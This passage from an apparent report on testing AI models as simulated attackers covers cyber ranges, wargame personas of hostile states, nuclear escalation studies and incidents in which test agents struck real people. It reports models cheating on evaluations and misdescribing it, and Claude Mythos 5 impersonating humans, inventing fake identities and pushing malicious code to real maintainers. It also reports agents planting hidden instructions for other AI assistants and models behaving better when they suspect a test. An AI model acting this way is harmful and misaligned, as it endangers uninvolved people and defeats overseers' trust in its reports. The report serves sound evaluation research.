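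Even a proper trial would compare the model with professional testers, who differ from the attackers a ministry fears. Professionals work within agreed rules, don't risk prison, and may be far more skilled than a typical criminal. They are a good measure of ability and a fair source of ideas about methods. But the client sets their aims, and they may not try to stay hidden unless the client asks them to.

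### Asking threat-intelligence analysts

An analyst who has followed a group for years can answer questions that comparing logs cannot, such as whether the group would have wanted this data, risked a valuable tool on such a minor target, or carried on after the first alarm. The Army and the European Central Bank both rely on such judgement when they approve a simulated enemy, and it is the most direct check on whether the model's aims and restraint match the group's.

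Experts still have little evidence for judging whether a model resembles a real attacker, since an attack that a group considered and abandoned usually leaves no trace. AI has also weakened one of the cues that analysts use. Anthropic concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, after seeing a lone activist, various criminals and a state spy each sustain campaigns that would recently have needed many skilled people. Google's analysts had exploit_agent's own files and comments written in Russian, but still did not name a group or a state. If experts find it this hard to tell real attackers apart, their opinion that a model resembles one of them deserves some caution.

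| Check | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping to ATT&CK | Obvious differences in methods | Very different operations can have similar lists |
| Documented campaigns | Pace, order of events and the human role | Careful attackers are missing from the record |
| Human testers on the same network | Relative ability, and noise if the network records it | Professionals have different rules and risks from criminals |
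| Analysts' review | Whether aims and restraint are plausible | Evidence about restraint is scarce |

None of these checks certifies that a model behaves like a real attacker. Guru and colleagues score how worrying an attacker's use of AI is, but they set no threshold at which a model counts as a faithful copy of a group. ATT&CK is a catalogue, so a supplier who advertises an AI attacker as "ATT&CK-aligned" has told the buyer only which vocabulary it uses. The buyer still has to ask for evidence of each of the four kinds of fidelity, and there may be none for restraint.

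### Who wrote the plan

In several of the real campaigns, the AI worked from a human's instructions, so a test should record how much planning help its model received. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that help. They did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre.

The researchers gave five models from 2025 a foothold in an isolated company network and asked them to reach a protected file. The second of two scenarios was harder and required more moves between machines. In one of three modes, the model followed an expert's plan. In another, it broke the goal into tasks itself, and in the last, it had to explore the network and plan everything without help.

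| Mode | Best result, easier scenario | Best result, harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's plan | 9 of 9 tasks (three models) | 6 of 10 tasks (two models) |
| Model's own task list | 19 of 20 tasks | 8 of 20 tasks |
| Fully autonomous | 16 of 20 tasks | 10 of 20 tasks |

Expert plans worked best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the easier scenario in 17 minutes with an expert plan. On its own, it worked for more than three hours, used nearly ten times as many tokens and didn't reach the file. The plan helped the weaker models less, and one of them completed only one of the nine tasks.

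The scores come from each model's best run, so they show what a model could do but not how often it would succeed. The fractions also aren't directly comparable across all rows, because the models wrote their own task lists in two of the modes. In the run that scored 19 of 20, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to get the administrator's login details but reached the file by another route. A tester measuring ability would call that a success, but one trying to copy a particular group's methods might call it a failure. A second copy of the same model judged each task, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand in the runs with expert plans.

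Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions. They tested five models and no people, so the comparison is an impression rather than a measurement. It is also dated, since newer models have taken over Zero Energy with no guidance beyond the goal. The lesson about test design is less dated. A score earned with an expert's plan reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's. It is a fair guide to what a skilled group could do by automating its own playbook, but it would overrate a novice who gives the model a one-sentence prompt.

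The agents may also have lacked restraint. They often got stuck repeating nearly the same failed action, and one task took nine attempts. On a monitored network, each attempt might have set off an alarm. The researchers left it to future work to study how easily defenders could detect the agents.

### Ranges where noise costs nothing

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for raising alarms, any of which would give a careful attacker a reason to hold back. A model could try a hundred passwords there and lose only a little time and money. On a real network, that might lock the account or lead someone to investigate.

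A noisy run on a range that doesn't reward stealth, such as AISI's earlier ones, is poor evidence that the model can't be quiet. Real attackers put a lot of effort into hiding. Guru and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the banned accounts had used AI for something that ATT&CK classes as defence evasion.

Research outside AISI has the same problem. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a follow-up to the Canadian study, used a range with no active defender and no penalty that would stop an agent once it was detected. Its results concern how well agents plan, act and recover from errors, and don't show how they would cope with an active defender.

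Even Zero Energy had nobody to respond to an intruder, though AISI has said it wants ranges with real-time incident response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one approach, in which AI defenders change the network while an AI attacker is working, and compares the attacker's performance with and without them. This gives the attacker an opponent to avoid, but testers would also have to check whether the defender is realistic, because software that reacts in seconds may behave nothing like a ministry's night shift.

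### Scores that come from cheating

A model can also score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

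Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could miss some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

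Some models searched the internet for the solution, while others probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. Neither shortcut would help a criminal inside a ministry's network, which has no published solution or scoring software. If a model captures the protected data this way, its score shows that it can exploit a flaw in the test, not that it could break into the target, let alone do so the way a real group would.

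Other cheating is harder to dismiss, such as when models attacked computers that weren't part of the task, including the one they were running on. Real attackers also go through neighbouring systems. Anthropic described a criminal who tricked an AI company's automated evaluation system into handing over its credentials, then used them to attack others. A model that reaches its target through the testers' own servers may be showing real ability, but it has exploited a weakness in the testers' systems, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated ministry could have kept it out.

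In one case, an accidental fault had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Evaluators need to check for cheating themselves because a model's own account of it is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews the records of its published capability evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results came from cheating. That is good reason to trust its published scores more than a supplier's unexplained percentage, though AISI warns that its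 methods may become less effective as models improve. Cheating has already caused serious problems for another evaluator, METR, in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

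## Models playing hostile states in wargames

A model that plays a hostile government is much easier to build than to test. When a model attacks a cyber range, testers can check whether it reached the protected data, but a wargame gives them no equally definite result to check. The real government has never faced the invented crisis, and if it ever faces a similar one, its leaders will probably keep their reasons secret.

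### Why governments want a machine for the role

People who can play Russia or China convincingly have usually studied the country for decades, and the ministries that employ them need them for other work. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) adds that human role-play is hard to scale up and that each analyst's biases shape the enemy they play.

League and Dawson (2026) also argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that organisers seldom run a human wargame often enough to separate the effect of a decision from the effect of who was playing. Players also tend to act because they have come to play a game, whereas real governments often wait. Repeating a game is easy with a model, but if the model is biased, every run will share that bias, and extra runs will only make the biased result look more certain.

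### What governments have announced

American agencies have published more plans than results. COMBAT, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to create an AI enemy brigade that would react in ways human role-players couldn't easily match. The U.S. Department of Defense's *COMBAT* (2023) describes these aims but gives no results.

The Generative Wargaming (GenWar) Lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to try language models as both red and blue players in early 2026. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather, one of the lab's leaders, said it would be hard to make a model imitate the Americans who normally play the enemy, and that whether it could imitate the enemy itself was "the much harder question". A model that only imitated those Americans would reproduce their ideas about the enemy,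 including the mistaken ones. The lab has a working tool, GenWar Sim, but it estimates the outcome of players' moves and doesn't play the enemy.

By January 2025, CIA analysts could question AI personas of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The New York Times' *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply it had deployed the tool. Nobody quoted in the article said how often the personas answer as the real leaders would.

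Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its games and may build personas of individual commanders. At the event Losey covered, the retired general David Deptula suggested that simulation would be especially useful in the case of China, which has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. But this also means there is little recent Chinese behaviour in war to check a persona against.

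Some AI adversaries have no persona. The Marine Corps scheduled a tournament called Mindgame, in which service members fight an AI in simulated battles, to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Harper (2026) explains in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the AI uses game theory to plan and adapt its moves. It may be a formidable opponent, but analysts will learn little from its wins and losses about how any particular country makes decisions.

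### Russia in the Arctic

The fullest public account of a language model playing a hostile state comes from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University. In November 2025, NSI had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. NSI wanted to evaluate the AI rather than train the participants. It used the off-the-shelf model with a prompt written for the game, so ChatGPT played a hostile persona with its usual safeguards in place.

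The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from the Northern Fleet. NATO had to decide whether the platform was a business venture or a military encroachment. The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though individual countries could still act. The model received the same incomplete information and produced one Russian decision per turn. A gamemaster checked its decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

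The game had five turns, counting the opening moves. According to Wolfe's main text, the turns covered about 24 hours in total, but according to an appendix, each turn covered about 24 hours. This discrepancy makes the pace hard to judge, because five rounds of pressure in one day would be far more aggressive than five over five days.

#### How the prompt weighed a decision

NSI's prompt told the model to consider what Russia's main institutions would want and gave each institution a weight. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the other institutions included the defence and foreign ministries, the domestic security service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (SVR). The weights could shift during the game. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic criticism of Russia grew.

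The prompt also set an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home:

penalty = (NATO retaliation + Chinese disapproval + domestic instability) ÷ 3

Because the penalty is an average of three risks, it can hide one very serious danger. If each risk runs from 0 to 1, a move with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and a 0.3 risk of each of the others gets a penalty of 0.5, the same as a move with a 0.5 risk of each. The penalty also covered only the risks of acting and left out the consequences of backing down, such as humiliation, which specialists consider central to Russian decisions.

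These numbers were instructions to a language model, and nothing ensured that it did the arithmetic. Wolfe found that the small shifts in weight made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour from turn to turn.

#### What the model did

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model used armed coast guard vessels to block the way. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. To discourage another attempt, it used deniable Russian operations underwater. At other points it mapped weak spots in undersea cables and justified naval restrictions as protection for civilian researchers.

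The attachés and four outside Russia specialists later judged much of this play realistic. The model combined military, diplomatic, economic and media pressure, kept a consistent approach over several turns and stayed below open war. It also divided the attachés. After the response to the boarding, some wanted NATO to keep pressing, while others wanted restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

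Their main criticism was that this Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move, and its Putin never pressured another head of state directly. One specialist compared real Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken and saw little of that in the model's play. The simulated state also worked too smoothly, with none of the supply problems, corruption or distorted reports that hamper real Russian operations. Some participants thought the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian aim.

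ChatGPT, playing Russia, also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland favourable terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Wolfe counts this as an error but also praises the model for inventing a legal framework that forced the attachés to debate how to respond. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose, so the attachés could not tell whether the simulated Russia was lying or ChatGPT was wrong.

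#### Why it was so calm

Wolfe gives two likely reasons for the model's restraint. The penalty encouraged caution, and models trained on a broad range of text tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers. The prompt also described Russia as a set of institutions and gave no guidance on Putin's temperament or appetite for risk. NSI reported only one version of the game, so its results can't show how much each factor contributed. Rerunning the game without the penalty would be a simple first test.

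Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader, with personal triggers and a tolerance for risk that can override the institutions. This may be hard to do well. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave simulated players extreme traits such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in how models of about the same generation played. The players were members of an advisory team rather than a single dictator, and newer models may follow a character better. Still, organisers should check that changing the profile changes the play before they rely on it.

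The model was also out of date, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the game. The most serious gap is that no human red team played Russia from the same briefing for comparison. Experienced players might also have avoided nuclear threats over a drilling platform, in which case the scenario, rather than the AI, would explain the restraint.

### Models beside human players

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players, although both played American officials. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the President during a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game.

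The game offered 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newest model resembled the experts least by this count. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two GPT-4 models were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. The researchers complained of "farcical harmony" in the discussions the models wrote between team members.

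*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2. It compared the models with groups of students on American MBA courses who had played four crisis simulations, each group representing one country or organisation. The models chose from the same lists of actions as the students.

The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each list had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little better than chance, if at all. Both groups had moved to more severe actions, but they had picked different ones.

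Agreement was lowest in the Arctic simulation, which included Russia. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation and showed little adversarial reasoning, as the Russia specialists had complained in NSI's game. They did this without an escalation penalty, which supports Wolfe's suspicion about training. But the prompt may also explain it, because it told each model to be a think-tank analyst and decide for every government in the simulation. A player who controls all sides has less reason to think like an enemy of any of them.

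Neither study shows how well a model imitates a foreign government, because the human participants were American students or mostly Western-oriented experts. The studies tested something closer to Mather's easier question, and the models had only mixed success even on that.

### Do models escalate too much or too little?

The Arctic game suggests that models are too restrained to play Russia, but other researchers have found the opposite. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which five models ran simulated countries for 14 days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

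In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They announced an intention but could then act differently. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw.

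The setting greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other models. It won three-quarters of its games with a deadline, and once went as far as a final nuclear warning. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training had rewarded the model for avoiding conflict, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint. Outsiders can't confirm the cause, but testing the model only in games without a deadline would have made it seem more restrained than it was.

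League and Dawson's AI players at first behaved much more peacefully than Payne's. Playing two nuclear-armed states in a border confrontation, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. League and Dawson suspect that the objective mattered more than any warlike disposition in the model. They can't be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and their game, unlike Payne's, let players invent moves rather than choose from a list.

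In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame the training text, which they consider heavy on coercion and nuclear strategy and light on de-escalation. Wolfe also points to training text, but uses it to explain why a model was too calm. Because training text is used to explain both results, the explanation is too vague to predict how the next model will behave.

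*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions on a much larger scale. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were far more common, and between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

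| Study | Who played | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 models in one US–China crisis | 214 experts | Similar frequency for 9 to 16 of 21 actions |
| Solopova and colleagues | 6 models in 4 simulations | MBA students | Same choice 25–54% of the time, then 16–33% |
| Payne | 3 models in 21 nuclear crises | None | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
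| League and Dawson | AI players in 3 versions of a border crisis | None | Nuclear war only after Red had orders to win |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models answering single questions | None | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

Payne's 95 per cent and Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent differ less than they appear to, because the first is a share of games and the second a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The counting method therefore explains a good part of the gap. The deadlines, the explicit contest for territory and the opponent's own escalation may explain the rest.

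The wording of a prompt can change how aggressively a model plays a national leader. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models in that role how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average score was 20.7. When one added sentence told them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Their priorities also appeared to change. The chance of success had been the biggest influence on 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties became the biggest influence on 12. The sentence was unusually blunt, and a subtler hint might have less effect. Even so, organisers who mention in the prompt that they are evaluating the AI risk getting a less aggressive opponent than they asked for.

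Models also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. NSI ran only one game, and a second could easily have gone differently.

Models have no fixed level of aggression that an organiser could correct for. Judging whether a model is too aggressive or not aggressive enough also requires a standard, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to provide one. The best an organiser can do is vary the model, the objective and the deadline, repeat each version many times, and distrust any conclusion that holds in only one version.

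### A convincing persona that is wrong

A virtual president answers at once, fluently and in character. An analyst's written assessment normally includes sources and a level of confidence, but a persona's answers can lack both and still sound more persuasive. The mistakes may also be biased in one direction. Officials who had learned from the Arctic game that Russia responds to a boarding with protests and export bans could be badly unprepared for a nuclear threat.

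A persona can also be misleadingly aggressive. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect real doctrine, since some states deliberately threaten early nuclear use, or the way English-language texts portray North Korea. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations, and a ministry that wanted a realistic North Korea would find the result believable in either case.

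The choice of model also affects how the simulated leader behaves. In one of Payne's scenarios, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. An organiser who attributed such a difference to the country's leader would be mistaking the model's behaviour for the leader's.

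Expert reviewers catch some of these problems, particularly clear errors such as the gas sales to Poland or the absence of any brinkmanship. Their approval is weaker evidence, because a model has learned about Russia partly from texts by the same kinds of experts who later judge it. When they recognise its behaviour as typical, this may only show that the model shares their picture of Russia.

A state's typical behaviour is also a poor guide to its most important decisions. Many specialists thought a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine was unlikely until it happened in February 2022. If a model playing Russia had ordered such an invasion in a 2021 wargame, evaluators might well have given it a lower score for realism.

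Revising the persona can make the problem worse. Suppose NSI adds the sensitivity to humiliation that its specialists found missing, then asks the same specialists whether the revised Russia persona is realistic. They will probably say yes, but mostly because NSI took their advice. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that copied human decisions in a wargame would capture how strange people are, individually and in groups. Adding sensitivity to humiliation to the prompt is unlikely to answer that objection.

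Organisers could test models better by having a human team and a model play Russia from the same briefing, then asking specialists to judge the moves without knowing which player made them. This would show whether the model is as convincing as a good role-player, though both could be wrong about how Russia would act. To test accuracy, an agency could record a persona's predictions about real decisions before they are made, and later compare their accuracy with that of its own analysts' forecasts. Past crises are less useful for this because the model's training data may include their outcomes.

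Until someone publishes such results, it is safer to use a persona to give the defenders problems to argue about. The package of moves after the boarding showed that the attachés disagreed about how far NATO should push when Russia was winning the public argument. That finding is about the attachés, so it doesn't depend on whether Russia would really have made those moves.

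## Tests in which models acted against real people and systems

A badly built persona can mislead the officials who play against it, but it cannot act outside the game. An agent on a cyber range has tools, and some testers also give it internet access. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents playing the attacker in their tests had targeted real people or organisations outside the exercise.

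### AISI's July 2026 incident

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download the tools they needed.

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which follows Anthropic's account, reports that the model first tried methods its instructions allowed and failed. It then came to believe that a machine on the range downloaded software from GitHub, a code-sharing website, and chose a project there to attack. The project's developers had no connection to the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, coincidental matches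 in keywords and network records led the model to mistake two unconnected developers for legitimate targets.

The model proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the developers while pretending to be human. An outside developer tested other code the model had uploaded and warned the developers that this code was malicious. The model then invented a second person to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the model was still pressing them when its token budget ran out.

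Agents also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to find. One agent left public messages offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge.

#### How often it happened

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
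| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Wilson's method would put Mythos 5's true rate between 11 and 35 per cent, but it assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub with instructions for reusing them. If one agent creates a fake account and three later agents use it, four runs contain unsanctioned actions, although only one agent came up with the fake account. An agent that found no such traces might misbehave less than 21 per cent of the time. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also depend partly on which agents found the traces.

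Some runs also had faulty instructions, so the 21 per cent figure combines results from two versions of the test. It describes those 43 runs and is a poor predictor of results in other people's runs.

#### Detection and harm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

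AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer who refused the code and the member of the public who opened it in a safe environment had not agreed to take part in a government test. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, and a more trusting or tired volunteer might have approved the code.

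AISI notified GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted others affected. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had resumed most evaluation work by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why AISI's agents could do it

The agents reached GitHub through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open, not by escaping from their sandbox. AISI ran them on virtual machines separated from its other systems and reported that none of them tried to break out or attack those systems. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later read the records of the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. This finding is slightly at odds with AISI's account, although guessing at the password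 was not an escape.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general security software that detected unusual traffic after the event.

The faulty instructions made matters worse because, in some runs, they barred the agent from the part of the simulated network that the intended solution went through. This gave the agent reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. AISI believes that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

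The agents' instructions did not forbid attacking outsiders or deceiving people, because AISI had not thought such a ban necessary for models with alignment training. An explicit ban would probably have prevented some of the attacks, but AISI could not have relied on it. In 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden part of the network anyway. Those attempts stayed within the range and went in the direction AISI had intended, but the model had no information showing this.

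The remaining cause was that the agents kept searching for a way to finish the task. Some of the ways they found involved deceiving people.

### What Mythos 5 said about its targets

A cyber range is full of invented companies and employees, so an agent is usually right to treat the people it meets there as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 called the maintainers it was attacking "personas". If this had been a reasonable mistake, AISI could have put most of the blame on the test's design. AISI and Anthropic separately examined whether the mistake was reasonable and published their findings on 23 October.

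*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's investigation. The researchers restarted the run from just before the model submitted its malicious code, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. They corrected the original run's summary of the model's earlier work, which had described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test.

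Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped and questioned it, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three, all made by Anthropic.

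#### Why AISI calls the justifications invalid

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that do not support that conclusion. The most common, given in 90 per cent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers use Claude, so the file is just as likely to belong to a real programmer as to a simulated one.

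Other reasons were circular. In about a third of the answers, the model argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In about a fifth, it said that the project fit the exercise's theme, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

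Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, whereas a confused model should make mistakes in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer invalid arguments that the maintainer wasn't real, so lack of ability doesn't explain these errors. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They concede that their evidence comes largely from what the models wrote, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

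When models continued the attack, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

#### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same run. Anthropic replayed it from different points, sometimes after editing the model's recorded reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from an early point, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic rewrote part of the reasoning to include a warning about possible harm to real people. Similar information made little difference once the attack was under way. The model then stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

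Timing probably explains much of the difference between the 13 per cent and AISI's finding that 16 pieces of evidence changed nothing. AISI intervened when the model was about to submit its code, while Anthropic's successful edit came earlier. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI gave it information and left it to draw the conclusion. Anthropic suggests that a model's previous steps create a kind of "momentum". If so, a warning would be much more effective before an attack than during one.

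### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cyber challenges in which a model could succeed honestly, fail, or attack outsiders, and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, as a share of its runs, and the main reason it gave when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
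|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can score low for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might have attacked more often in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 usually reached the limit on how much text it could process before its run was due to end, so its true rate may be higher.

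Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. OpenAI's models got worse, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September.

Both investigations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked less, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much their training explains this. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. In its replays of the AISI run, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. AISI replies that the newer models also suspect more often that their alignment is being tested, and that models which suspect this generally don't attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its simulated runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in a job where it sees no sign of one.

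Recognising a simulation can also distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence for its view. In research on its own incidents, published in September, it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that test measured reasoning rather than attacks, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Its simulation of one of those incidents also produced a much smaller improvement than AISI's. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. An official deciding how tightly to contain a newer model should side with AISI and not count on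 the improvement.

### Anthropic's company evaluations

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during its own cyber evaluations, all built with the same outside partner. It had meant to keep the models off the internet, and the prompts stated that they had no access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in these tests.

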